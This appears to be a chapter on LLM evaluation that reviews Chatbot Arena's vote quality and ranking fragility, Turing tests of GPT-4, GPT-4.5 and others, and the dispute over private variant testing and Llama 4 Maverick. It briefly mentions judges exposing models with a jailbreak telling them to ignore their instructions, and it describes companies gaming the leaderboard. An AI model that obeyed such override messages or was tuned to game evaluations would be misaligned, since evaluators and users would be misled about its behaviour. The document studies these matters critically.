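Chiang and colleagues tested the quality of the votes by having experts rejudge some of the battles. They randomly sampled battles between GPT-4-Turbo and one of two weaker models, Llama 2 13B and GPT-3.5-Turbo. The experts were Berkeley graduate students who did not know which model had written which answer. The students checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each pair.

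| | Against Llama 2 13B | Against GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd agrees with expert 1 | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| Crowd agrees with expert 2 | 77.8% | 83.1% |
| The two experts agree | 89.8% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4-Turbo's win rate, crowd | 81.2% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4-Turbo's win rate, expert 1 | 89.4% | 82.5% |
| GPT-4-Turbo's win rate, expert 2 | 86.9% | 89.4% |

Chiang and colleagues took these figures as support for the crowd's votes. The experts disagreed with each other in 10–20% of cases, mostly over prompts with no correct answer. In comparisons involving GPT-3.5-Turbo, one expert agreed with the crowd more often than with the other expert. Where the crowd did worse, it was mainly because voters had made mistakes or missed factual errors.

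Those oversights narrowed the measured gap between models, because voters who miss errors give the weaker model votes it wouldn't get from a careful reader. The crowd and the experts agreed that GPT-4-Turbo was better than Llama 2, but its win rate corresponds to a lead of about 250 rating points in the crowd's votes and about 370 in the first expert's.

The agreement rates are weaker evidence of the voters' judgment than they seem, because GPT-4-Turbo was so much stronger than its opponents. The experts gave it win rates of 83–89%. If few of their verdicts were ties, a voter who always chose GPT-4-Turbo without reading anything would have agreed with them at about that rate, which is at least as often as the real voters did. Lopsided battles can show that a crowd recognises a large difference in quality, but not how well it separates two leading models whose answers are both fluent and mostly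 correct. An expert check of closely matched pairs would have been a harder test.

### How few votes can change first place

The order of the leading models can depend on very few votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that removing two of the 57,477 votes Arena had released to the public was enough to change the top-ranked model.

The method estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models, removes the votes that contribute most, and refits the ratings to confirm the result. The top two models were both preview versions of GPT-4. The second-place model had lost one battle to the model in 43rd place and one to the model in 45th, and removing those two votes moved it into first.

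Defeats like these count heavily because they are unexpected. A model rated 300 points above its opponent should win about 85% of the time, so a loss lowers its rating more than five times as much as a win raises it. One careless vote for a weak model can therefore cancel several considered ones. Huang and colleagues had a stronger AI model review the two battles, and it judged both votes to be unlike what a typical user would prefer.

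Such votes are very unlikely to disappear by chance. When Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of the votes, about 575, the leader kept its place in 77 of 100 trials, and when they removed a random 0.1%, it kept its place in 97% of trials. Arena's official ranks are also slightly more stable than the raw order, because models with overlapping confidence intervals share a rank. Even so, removing 29 votes was enough to change which models shared first place.

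The problem isn't limited to AI or to untrained judges. In a set of almost 110,000 professional basketball games, removing 17 changed which team ranked first. The ranking was much more stable in MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully designed questions, where Huang and colleagues had to remove 92 of 3,355 expert votes, or 2.7%, to change the top model. They credit the expert judges and the better questions, but MT-bench compared only six models, and the top two may have been further apart.

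This fragility mostly affects close contests. Two votes could swap the GPT-4 previews because their ratings were nearly equal, but a handful of votes would not have moved the 43rd-place model to the top. A buyer can reasonably treat neighbours on the leaderboard as tied. Those few votes matter more to a company that wants to advertise first place. Huang and colleagues cite an experiment in which a few hundred rigged votes, among 1.7 million, significantly changed the top of the ranking.

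## Turing tests of language models, 2023–2026

While visitors to Chatbot Arena were choosing between answers, other researchers used the same generation of models to test whether people can tell a machine from a person, as Turing had asked. An early example was "Human or Not?", an online game that Jannai and colleagues ran in 2023. Each player chatted for two minutes with a language model or another player, then guessed which it was. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reports that players recognised humans 73% of the time and bots 60% of the time, so the bots passed in about 40% of their games. But players had only 20 seconds for each message, and they had to show that they were human while judging their partner. The game also had no weak program to check whether players were paying attention.

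Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at UC San Diego, designed a test without these limits and then ran several more. Each of their main experiments included ELIZA, a 1960s program that turns a user's own words into questions. Because ELIZA stays the same, differences in its scores between experiments can suggest that the judges have changed.

### The public online test

In Jones and Bergen's first test, an interrogator talked to one hidden partner for up to five minutes, then declared it human or AI. Jones and Bergen recruited players through social media and let them play as often as they liked. They dropped about 2,100 games in which the interrogator had faced an AI in each of the previous three games, because these interrogators tended to assume that no humans were online. That left 4,730 games, 793 of them with a human partner.

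The machines were ELIZA and 45 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The GPT versions differed in their prompts (the written instructions a model receives before the conversation) and in a setting that controls how varied the model's wording is. The software delayed each reply to imitate typing.

GPT-4's pass rate varied widely with the prompt it was given. The most successful prompt, code-named Dragon, told GPT-4 to be young and a bit sassy, to type mostly in lower case, and to admit that it didn't know much and was bad at maths. It passed in 49.7% of 855 games. Another prompt, Juliet, told the model that it was a brilliant and ruthless artificial intelligence and listed the ways people spot machines. In an earlier analysis of the same experiment, Jones and Bergen (October 2023) reported that GPT-4 passed in 25% of 63 games with this prompt. Describing a character seems to have worked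 better than explaining the problem, although the two prompts differed in many other ways.

Judges accepted real people as human in 66% of games, GPT-4's Dragon version in 50%, ELIZA in 22%, and GPT-3.5 with its best prompt in 20%. Dragon's result exceeded the 30% error rate that Turing forecast. Judges could still tell Dragon from real people to some extent, since they accepted real people more often. In a test with one partner at a time, a 50% pass rate doesn't mean that judges were guessing. Jones and Bergen called the outcome ambiguous.

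### Why ELIZA kept up with GPT-3.5

The two-point difference between ELIZA and GPT-3.5 means little, because ELIZA played 171 games and GPT-3.5 with its best prompt played only 79. It is still surprising that such a simple program did as well as a modern language model instructed to pass as human.

Jones and Bergen suggest three reasons why some judges took ELIZA for a human. It lacked the wordiness and helpfulness that people had learned to expect from language models by 2023. It also made few claims, so judges had few chances to catch it saying something false. And some judges thought it was "too bad" to be a current AI. In the later three-party test, people who picked ELIZA over a real human gave similar reasons, such as that it was sarcastic or too rude to be an AI.

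Weizenbaum worried about users who saw understanding in the program, but these judges noticed that its replies were poor and took this as a sign of a human. In 1991 a judge had made the same kind of inference about Cynthia Clay, who seemed to know too much about Shakespeare to be a person. Both verdicts depended on what the judges thought computers were like. Evasive, clumsy replies suggested a machine when most chatbots wrote that way, but they were weaker evidence after the best-known chatbots became fluent and eager to please.

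### Judges who improved with practice

Judges in the online test became more accurate as they played more games. Jones and Bergen published pass rates for judges' first games and for all games, from which one can calculate approximate rates for the later games.

| Partner | First games | Later games | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 63% of 308 | 68% of 485 | 66% of 793 |
| GPT-4 with the Dragon prompt | 51% of 709 | 43% of 146 | 50% of 855 |
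| GPT-4 with the November prompt | 43% of 87 | 28% of 359 | 31% of 446 |
| ELIZA | 15% of 39 | 24% of 132 | 22% of 171 |

Practised judges accepted GPT-4 as human less often and real people slightly more often. This suggests that they got better at telling the two apart, since greater suspicion alone would have made them accept fewer of both. They also accepted ELIZA more often, perhaps because they had already met several language models and were looking for signs that ELIZA didn't show. But first-time judges accepted ELIZA in only about six of 39 games, and chance could easily explain the difference.

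The evidence for learning has weaknesses. In October 2023, with 1,405 games, Jones and Bergen had found no effect of practice. The effect in the full data is so strong that a larger sample alone is unlikely to explain the change. Some of the apparent learning may reflect easier opponents in later games. Dragon was the hardest machine to detect, and 83% of its games were a judge's first, against 20% for November. The statistical model that Jones and Bergen describe includes the judge and the number of games played but not which machine the judge faced. Easier opponents can't explain why judges also improved with human partners, or why November did worse in later games. Nearly half of the participants played only once, so those who kept playing may also have been better judges from the start.

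The uneven mix of beginners and practised judges also affects the comparison of prompts. Over all games, the Dragon prompt beat the November prompt by 19 points. In first games, where the judges were equally inexperienced, its lead was 8 points, which could be chance. Much of Dragon's advantage may therefore have come from its mix of judges.

### One game for each judge

The next experiment avoided this problem by letting everyone play just once. For *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), Jones and Bergen recruited 500 people through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. One group served as human partners. The other four groups each judged either GPT-4, GPT-3.5, ELIZA or a human, without knowing which. Both language models received a slightly edited version of the Dragon prompt. Jones and Bergen registered their predictions in advance, including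 that judges would recognise ELIZA as a machine but not GPT-4.

Judges decided that GPT-4 was human in 54% of its games, GPT-3.5 in 50%, ELIZA in 22% and real people in 67%. They were no better than chance at identifying GPT-4, although they judged real people to be human significantly more often.

GPT-3.5's 50% pass rate is odd, because with the original Dragon prompt it had passed only 14% of 28 games online. The jump is too large to put down to chance. The paid workers don't seem to have been more trusting in general than the volunteers who had sought out a Turing test, because they accepted ELIZA and real people at almost exactly the same rates as the volunteers had. More likely, OpenAI's updates to GPT-3.5 or the changes to the prompt helped, or the volunteers knew ChatGPT's habits better.

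Judges' own reports of what they know don't establish whether knowledge of AI makes them more accurate. In the full online data, people who said they knew something about language models were more accurate than those who said they knew nothing. But Jones and Bergen had found no such effect in their first analysis, and they found none in the 2024 experiment or the three-party tests that followed. How often people used chatbots made no consistent difference either. Self-reports may also be a poor measure of relevant knowledge, since someone can use a chatbot every day without learning how it behaves when told to imitate a teenager.

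### Why real people should become harder to recognise

Real people passed in only two thirds of games. A few volunteers in the online test pretended to be machines for fun, but the paid workers did no better. Jones and Bergen argue that the human score depends on what judges believe machines can do. A coherent reply is enough to show that the partner is human when machines write poorly, but once machines write coherently too, the judge needs some further sign, such as an unusual personal detail or a joke that fits the moment. Many people provide nothing like that in five minutes of small talk with a stranger. As machines improve, judges should therefore mistake more people for machines.

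So far the scores don't show this decline. Judges recognised humans 73% of the time in "Human or Not?", 66% in the full online test and 67% in the 2024 experiment. The published version of the 2024 paper (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) added a test with undergraduates, in which humans passed 71% of the time. These tests had different judges and covered only a short period, so differences between them could hide a modest decline. The prediction also concerns what judges believe about machines, and many people's beliefs may lag well behind the technology.

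In the undergraduate test, GPT-4o with the same prompt passed in 77% of its games, slightly more often than the humans. This was a stronger result than that of GPT-4, which had passed in 54% of its games while humans passed in 67%. The obvious next step was to have judges compare a machine and a person directly.

### The three-party test

Jones and Bergen released the first results of a three-party Turing test in 2025, and PNAS published the full paper, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), in May 2026. Each judge talked to a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose which was the human.

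As in Turing's 1950 game, a suspicious judge can't reject both partners. The format also makes 50% a natural standard, since a judge who can't tell the difference will pick the machine half the time. To see how the formats compare, suppose that judges form an impression of how human each partner seems, that these impressions vary equally for people and machines, and that judges choose whichever partner seems more human. If judges in a two-party test accept a share $m$ of machines and a share $h$ of people, the expected pass rate in a three-party test is

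$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{z(m) - z(h)}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $z$ converts a proportion to its normal-curve value and $\Phi$ converts it back. For ELIZA, with $m$ at 22% and $h$ at 67%, the formula gives 20%. GPT-4's 54% in the same experiment becomes 41%, which would count as a failure if there were enough games to establish it. GPT-4o's 77%, against 71% for humans, becomes 55%.

Jones and Bergen ran the test separately with 126 undergraduates and 158 Prolific workers. Each participant played four rounds as a judge and four as the human partner, and nobody learned after a round whether the judge had guessed correctly. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B played with two kinds of prompt. In the shorter one, Jones and Bergen told the models that they were in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that they were human, and gave them useful facts such as recent news. The persona prompt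 added the character of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific workers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% of 107 | 76% of 147 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, persona | 45% of 108 | 65% of 139 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, no persona | 26% of 53 | 47% of 70 |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% of 65 | 42% of 76 |
| ELIZA | 18% of 60 | 27% of 73 |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% of 54 | 25% of 71 |

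Across both groups, judges chose GPT-4.5 over the real human 73% of the time when the model had a persona and 36% of the time when it didn't. ELIZA scored 23%, close to the 20% that the formula predicts, and GPT-4o without a persona scored 21%. ELIZA's low score shows that the judges weren't just guessing.

Every machine did worse with the undergraduates, by between 6 and 21 points. Jones and Bergen think students could ask about things they had in common, such as campus slang and places to eat. The human partners were also students and could answer such questions, so the gap needn't mean that students were better judges in general. Local knowledge didn't reliably help judges spot the machine, since most students still picked GPT-4.5 over another student. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) also found that judges in a Finnish-language test did no better than chance.

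### What judges looked for

Turing imagined interrogators asking about chess, arithmetic and poetry. In the three-party test, judges asked questions about knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games. They made small talk in 61%, and in half the games they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. When they explained their choices, they most often mentioned style, such as a typo or a more natural turn of phrase, followed by how smoothly the conversation had gone, though some could say only that one partner felt right.

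Popular questions, such as those about the weather or human experiences, were often the least useful to judges, perhaps because a model has read many descriptions of experiences like falling in love. Judges did best when they typed nonsense or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to make a model abandon its instructions, such as one telling it to ignore everything it had been told. Weintraub had suggested gibberish as a way to expose his own program in 1991. Few judges in the new test tried these methods, and those who did may have been more skilful anyway, so the figures don't prove that the methods would help everyone.

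Judges who picked a partner as the human because it lacked some piece of knowledge were right more often than most other judges. But the persona prompts in the earlier tests had already told models to act as if they knew little, which suggests that this cue will become less reliable if enough prompt writers use it.

Style was a less dependable cue. Judges in the online test had accused machines of being too formal and too informal, and of having grammar that was too good or unconvincingly bad. They often cited an informal tone when they mistook a machine for a human, but seldom when they correctly identified a person. Slang helped machines pass as human because judges expected machines to write formally, even though real people weren't especially likely to use slang.

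Jones and Bergen point out that judges compare both partners with their own ideas of a human and an AI, which helps explain how a machine could seem more human than people do. A model can fit the first idea and avoid the second better than a particular student who is dull or stiff. The human partners were not told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, and might have matched the model if they had been. Jones and Bergen also expect the results to change quickly as people's expectations change. If judges came to associate lower-case slang with language models, the same persona could make the machine easier to identify.

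### Does the persona make the test too easy?

The persona prompt resembles the invented characters of the Loebner Prize, and critics have compared it with the chatbot Eugene Goostman, whose character's age and poor English excused its mistakes. Without the persona prompt, GPT-4.5 didn't do significantly better than ELIZA with either group. A page of advice on slang and personality can double a model's score, which is a difficulty for the view that the test measures intelligence.

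Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs instructions from somebody, and that developers could train a model to behave the same way without a prompt. They also argue that superficial tricks can't fully explain a win in a three-party test, because the machine has to seem more human than the person it is compared with. This second argument is only partly convincing, since the judge may prefer the machine for superficial reasons too. But the persona didn't limit the conversation as Goostman's did. The model had to stay in character while answering whatever the judge asked.

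Bergen draws a narrower conclusion from the gap between the prompts. He says in *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, UC San Diego's announcement of the PNAS paper, that the models can appear humanlike but may be less able to work out for themselves how to do it. In these experiments, people worked that out by writing prompts, reading the transcripts and revising. The 73% score therefore reflects the combined performance of GPT-4.5 and its prompt writers, who had learned from thousands of earlier verdicts what judges accept.

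### Fifteen minutes instead of five

Five minutes may be too short for judges to detect a good imitation, so Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 205 new Prolific workers and 15-minute games. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 instead, with the same persona. Judges picked GPT-5 over the human in 59% of 150 games, Llama in 56% of 151 and ELIZA in 17% of 95.

Both language models passed again, but the time limit may still matter. GPT-5's 59% can't be compared directly with GPT-4.5's 76% among Prolific workers, because both the model and the time limit changed. Llama and ELIZA offer a better comparison. Llama fell from 65% in the five-minute test with Prolific workers to 56%, and ELIZA fell from 27% to 17%. Either fall alone could be due to chance, but chance is less likely to explain both.

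Longer conversations could explain the falls, since they give judges more chances to notice something wrong. In the five-minute test, judges had been more accurate against Llama in longer games. But the new judges also took part at least several months later, after more exposure to chatbots, which may have made them harder to fool. To separate the two explanations, Jones and Bergen would have had to give some of the new judges the old five-minute limit.

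### Tests in which judges easily found the machine

Two other research teams reached the opposite result with three-party tests. Restrepo Echavarría ran ten tests of ChatGPT-4, and the interrogators correctly identified the machine in nine. They said they recognized it because its answers were more intelligent than the person's. Interrogators who were guessing would get at least nine right only about 1% of the time. But ten tests are too few to measure a pass rate precisely, and the 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to about 45%. Giunti (2025), in *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test*, disputes both the conclusion that ChatGPT-4 fails and the claim that nobody had previously run a minimally serious test.

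In *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025) tried to follow Turing's 1950 paper as closely as they could. At the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, they ran 37 games between a person and GPT-4-Turbo and 37 between a man and a woman, with no time limit. For the computer games, they excluded students of computer science and philosophy, following Turing's rule against expert jurors.

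Interrogators identified the computer in 36 of 37 games, or 97%. In the games between a man and a woman, they were right 43% of the time. GPT-4-Turbo failed by a wide margin under Turing's criterion, which compares these two figures. The man–woman result didn't differ significantly from chance, so Temtsin and colleagues suggest that later researchers could save effort by using 50% as the standard.

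The Canterbury researchers attribute other studies' more favourable results for language models to the five-minute limit. Their own games with a computer player lasted 14 minutes on average, and only four of the 74 games in the whole experiment ended within five minutes. Yet they found no relation between a game's length and whether the interrogator was right. This finding isn't decisive, because interrogators chose when to stop and may have done so as soon as they felt sure. The 15-minute replication is stronger evidence against their explanation, since its judges had about as much time as the Canterbury interrogators and still couldn't pick out GPT-5 or Llama.

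The model might explain some of the difference. GPT-4-Turbo was older than GPT-4.5, and the undergraduates in San Diego also identified GPT-4o as an AI most of the time when it had no persona. But a newer model wasn't enough by itself. Those students identified GPT-4.5 in 72% of games when it had no persona and only 31% when it had one. The judges came from the same pool and had the same time limit in both cases, so the 41-point drop came from the model's instructions.

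The instructions in Canterbury were very different from Dragon's. Temtsin and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo to be a student at the university, make frequent grammatical errors, answer "in formal language" and rarely ask questions. Judges in San Diego's online test recognised machines partly by their formality, and formal sentences with deliberate errors are an odd combination. The prompt also asked the model to wait before answering, but the surrounding software has to create that delay, as it did in Jones and Bergen's tests. If nothing delayed the replies, their speed would have been another clue.

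Temtsin and colleagues see the carefully written persona as a reason to doubt the passes, although Turing's rules allow such tricks. At Canterbury, one model with one set of instructions failed badly, which does not rule out another model passing with better instructions. Nobody in these studies tested a model with the San Diego persona on the Canterbury interrogators. That comparison would show most directly how much of the disagreement came from the prompt.

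## Private testing and selective reporting on Arena, 2025

Like the prompt writers in the Turing tests, AI companies could learn from earlier verdicts what judges accept. Chatbot Arena let them test unreleased models on its voters under code names, see the ratings in private and then decide which version to publish.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued that this practice and several others had distorted Arena's ranking. They acknowledged that many of them worked at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the site. Arena's operator, LMArena, disputed much of the paper but changed some of the site's rules.

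### What the audit found

Singh and colleagues combined published votes, old copies of the leaderboard and Cohere's own records, covering about 2 million battles and 243 public models from 42 providers. Private models did not appear in the published data, so the researchers also collected 5,864 battles from the site between January and March 2025. They asked the models who they were, a question that voids the vote, and attributed a code-named model to a company if it consistently named that company.

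In this way they found 27 private models from Meta on the main leaderboard, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon. Another 16 from Meta appeared only on the image leaderboard, bringing its total to 43. They found none from academic labs.

Asking models who they are is an imperfect way to identify their makers. Fourteen models never named a maker, and some of LMArena's own experimental systems identified themselves as ChatGPT. A model another company built on Meta's open Llama models might also have called itself Llama. The data was collected while Meta was preparing to release Llama 4, so the count probably overstates how much Meta usually tested. But private testing was clearly common. LMArena's anniversary post, *Celebrating Community Impact*, counted more than 300 pre-release tests and more than 400 public models.

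Testing also gave companies data. A company that runs its own model for Arena receives every prompt the site sends to that model. Singh and colleagues estimated from the number of battles that OpenAI had received 20.4% of this traffic and Google 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download but often under restrictive licences, together received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%. Every battle sends the same prompt to two models, so these are shares of requests rather than of distinct prompts.

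A model also collects more data if the site shows it more often. On their busiest days, one OpenAI model and one Google model each appeared in 34% of the sampled battles, while the highest figure for Reka, a small company, was 3.3%. These peaks exaggerate the usual difference. OpenAI's peak came from 100 battles on 28 February 2025, when its GPT-4.5 was new, and Arena deliberately shows new models more often. A company with many models also has more chances for one of them to have an unusually high share on some day.

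Finally, Arena had stopped showing most of its older models. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had played ten or fewer battles on average between 3 March and 23 April 2025, although the official list of retired models contained only 47. The paper describes all 205 as "silently deprecated", but its breakdown implies that about 38 of them were on the official list, so about 167 were unlisted. Arena had retired or stopped showing 80% of the proprietary models and nearly 90% of the open ones, a much smaller gap than the gap in data.

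Retiring models can distort ratings when the prompts change. The share of Arena prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, but a model retired by then kept a rating based on the earlier mix. Singh and colleagues demonstrated the effect by simulating four models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first kind but only 20% on the second. When the battles shifted from the first kind to the second, retiring D halfway through changed the models' ranking. A change in voters' standards could cause the same problem, because a retired model's rating would still reflect the standards voters had when it was active.

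### How much the best of 27 scores exaggerates

An Arena score is partly luck, since a different set of voters and prompts would have produced a slightly different number. Suppose a company tests 27 equally good variants of a model and publishes only the one with the highest score. Suppose also that each score has a standard error of 10 points, which is roughly what 1,200 votes against evenly matched opponents would give.

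That score will be less than $x$ points above the true rating only if all 27 scores are. The probability is

$$P(\text{best} < x) = \Phi\left(\frac{x}{10}\right)^{27}$$

where $\Phi$ is the share of a normal curve below a given value. The probability reaches one half when $\Phi$ is about 0.975, which happens at 19.5 points. The average is slightly higher, at 20 points. The company can therefore expect to gain 20 points without having improved anything.

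With the same standard error, the expected excess is about 6 points for two variants, 15 for ten and 22 for fifty, so most of the gain comes from the first ten. In their appendix, Singh and colleagues use the approximation $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard error and $N$ the number of variants. This somewhat overestimates the excess for numbers of variants in this range, giving 26 points for 27 variants.

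In practice the variants differ, because developers train them in different ways. Suppose their true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points around the average, and the standard error is still 10. The scores then have a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{20^2 + 10^2} \approx 22.4$$

and the best of 27 will on average be about 45 points above the average variant. True differences account for 400/500, or 80%, of the variance, and on average for the same share of the winner's lead. The chosen model is therefore really about 36 points better than the average variant, and its score is only about 9 points too high. Larger real differences produce a larger gain from testing, but less of that gain is luck.

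Singh and colleagues call the whole gain bias. This makes sense if the leaderboard is meant to compare companies under equal conditions, since a company that tests one version can't pick the best of 27. But it is misleading for someone who wants to use the model the company released, because the 36 points are a real gain for that user, at least if the user shares the preferences of Arena's voters.

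New votes gradually remove the lucky part but leave the real part. If luck has made a score based on 1,200 votes 20 points too high, adding 1,200 votes on the published model will reduce the excess to about 10 points, and adding 10,800 will reduce it to about 2.

Singh and colleagues also tested the effect on the live site by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya Vision 8B. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. They then submitted two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B, both of which Cohere had considered strong candidates for release. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

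### Training on Arena's data

Arena's founders relied on new prompts to stop developers from preparing for the test, but some prompts were repeated. Cohere's records contained 197,217 single-prompt conversations from Arena between November 2024 and April 2025. Of the prompts from December, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. Most prompts were new, so a developer couldn't do well by memorising answers alone, but it could learn from old prompts what kinds of question to expect.

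To measure how much such data might help, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small Cohere model. Each version had the same amount of training but a different share of Arena battles in its data. The researchers compared each version with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena, with GPT-4o as the judge. They also gave each version MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test.

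| Arena's share of the training data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, a relative gain of 112% according to the paper's abstract. The MMLU scores didn't rise, so Singh and colleagues warned of overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of one test instead of improving in general. But practice with chat prompts would not necessarily help with a multiple-choice exam. It might still have improved the model's conversations with people elsewhere, which the experiment didn't test.

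The experiment also used GPT-4o instead of human voters to judge the answers. Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard's rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but this may not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena's data. The experiment is good evidence that such data helps a model answer Arena's prompts in a way GPT-4o prefers, but it doesn't show how many rating points the same training would add when humans vote.

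### Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it announced that an "experimental chat version" of Maverick, one of the new models, had scored 1417 on Arena. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the announcement, notes that Meta had not released this version. The experimental version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. When the NeurIPS conference accepted *The Leaderboard Illusion* later that year, the paper's new abstract no longer named Meta, but said that one provider had tested 27 private variants before publishing a model in second place.

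LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental Maverick's battles, and The Decoder (2025) reported that this version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. Users noticed that the version released for download lacked this expressive style. When LMArena ranked the released version, it came 32nd, below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* noted that most of the models above it had been available for some time.

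Luck in choosing among variants can't plausibly explain a gap of thirty places. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, a difference of 38 points covered only nine models, so an excess of 20 points would usually move a model only a few places. Measured style doesn't explain much of the gap either. The Decoder reported that the experimental version fell only from second to fifth under style control, Arena's correction for length and formatting. It also dropped when LMArena adjusted for tone and emojis. The rest of the gap must come from features not covered by these corrections or from real differences in answer quality.

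LMArena blamed Meta in a statement that the programmer Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. LMArena wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and promised to update its own policies. But Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out that no rule specifically prohibited customised models and that the model's name included the word "Experimental". LMArena may share some of the blame, because a policy from LMSYS (2024), the group that founded Arena, said that the leaderboard would include only models that outsiders could use, and this version seems not to have qualified.

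### LMArena's reply

LMArena first responded to *The Leaderboard Illusion* by saying that companies could not simply report their highest test score, because it published scores only for released models. Willison objected that this missed the main point, since a company can test dozens of versions, release the one with the highest score, and leave the other scores unpublished.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* then answered the paper claim by claim. It rightly rejected the claim that private testing could add more than 100 points, because this figure came from a simulation in which Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread of scores. The paper is also inconsistent, reporting a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 from twenty in another.

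LMArena put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. For 50 equally good variants, the exact calculation gives about 14 points and Singh and colleagues' approximation about 18. The two sides therefore nearly agree on how much luck adds, but they disagree about the gain from real differences between variants. LMArena argued that any larger boost must come from substantial improvements, which it welcomes because it believes a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. The Maverick episode weakens this argument, since a version that does well with Arena's voters may not be the one the company gives its users.

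LMArena also objected to the test with identical copies because the confidence intervals of the two scores overlapped. The intervals did overlap, and two copies with intervals that wide will differ by about 12 points on average. But the test was meant to show how much the scores of identical copies can differ by chance, and a company that publishes only the higher score benefits from the difference whether or not it is statistically significant.

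LMArena responded to the charge of favouritism by saying that any company could test as many variants as the site had room for. It said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. This comparison omits Meta, for which Singh and colleagues had counted 43.

LMArena denied that it had an "unstated policy", saying that its rules on private testing had been public since March 2024. The text LMSYS published that year does say that companies could test models anonymously, withdraw them and receive the results in private. But it doesn't say that a company could test many variants at once, so a small lab that read the rules would not have learned that it could test 27 versions.

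Two other disputes are easier to settle. LMArena said the share of open models was 40.9%, not the 8.8% given in the paper. The revised paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for open-weight ones, or 38.6% together, so the two sides mostly disagreed about which models count as open. LMArena also objected, correctly, that the 112% gain was measured on ArenaHard by an AI judge, not by Arena's voters.

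LMArena didn't dispute that it showed some models more often than others. It said it favoured the best ones, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. That is a reasonable aim for a website, but the practice still gives the leading companies more data.

### What changed

LMArena promised to state openly that companies could test several variants, to mark retired models, and to label some scores as provisional. It had done the first two by mid-2025. Its *Chatbot Arena Policy* mentions multiple variants and a public list, begun on 15 June, of retired models. In the policy, LMArena also promised that from 1 July it would release all the votes behind the public leaderboard so that others could reproduce it.

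LMArena introduced the label on 18 September 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. It had planned to use the label only when a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, and to remove it after 2,000 new votes. The final rule applies more widely than LMArena had promised, because it covers every model that a company tested anonymously before release. But it sets the threshold for removal only as "enough fresh votes", so outsiders can't tell exactly when a score should lose the label.

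Singh and colleagues made five main recommendations. Arena's policy in force in autumn 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, adopts only one of them in full.

| Recommendation | Arena's rules in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every model tested | Scores of unreleased models go only to the company |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | No stated limit, except the site's capacity |
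| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | No such rule |
| Choose pairs so as to reduce uncertainty in the ratings | Usually equal chances for public models, with exceptions |
| List all retired models | Public list |

The new rules deal more directly with the Maverick problem. A company that wants an early place on the leaderboard must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. At least one model in every battle must also be public. However, Arena now promises to share only "a fraction" of the data it collects, less than LMArena promised in 2025.

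The rules still allow a company to test many variants, keep the results private and release the one that scores highest. New votes will correct the part of its score that was due to luck, but readers of the leaderboard won't know how many versions the company tried. Singh and colleagues presented all four of their main findings again at NeurIPS, including the one on private testing. They had not studied deliberate vote manipulation, which other researchers consider a separate threat to such rankings.

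### Why this is gaming and not judge drift

Choosing the best of 27 scores can raise a company's rating even if every voter keeps the same standards. If the variants are identical, the whole gain comes from choosing which score to publish. A company that tests different variants gains by finding out what voters like. The two versions of Maverick also received their ranks within days of each other, which left almost no time for voters' standards to change.

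Still, gaming could cause judge drift later. If companies keep making their models more expressive, as LMArena had already noticed them doing, voters will see more long, cheerful answers on Arena and in the products they use every day. According to adaptation-level theory, people judge things against a running average of their experience, so these answers will then seem ordinary. Plain answers might seem curt by comparison, or voters might tire of enthusiasm and prefer them. Voters could adapt to flattery in the same way. None of these studies followed voters over time, so this remains a prediction.

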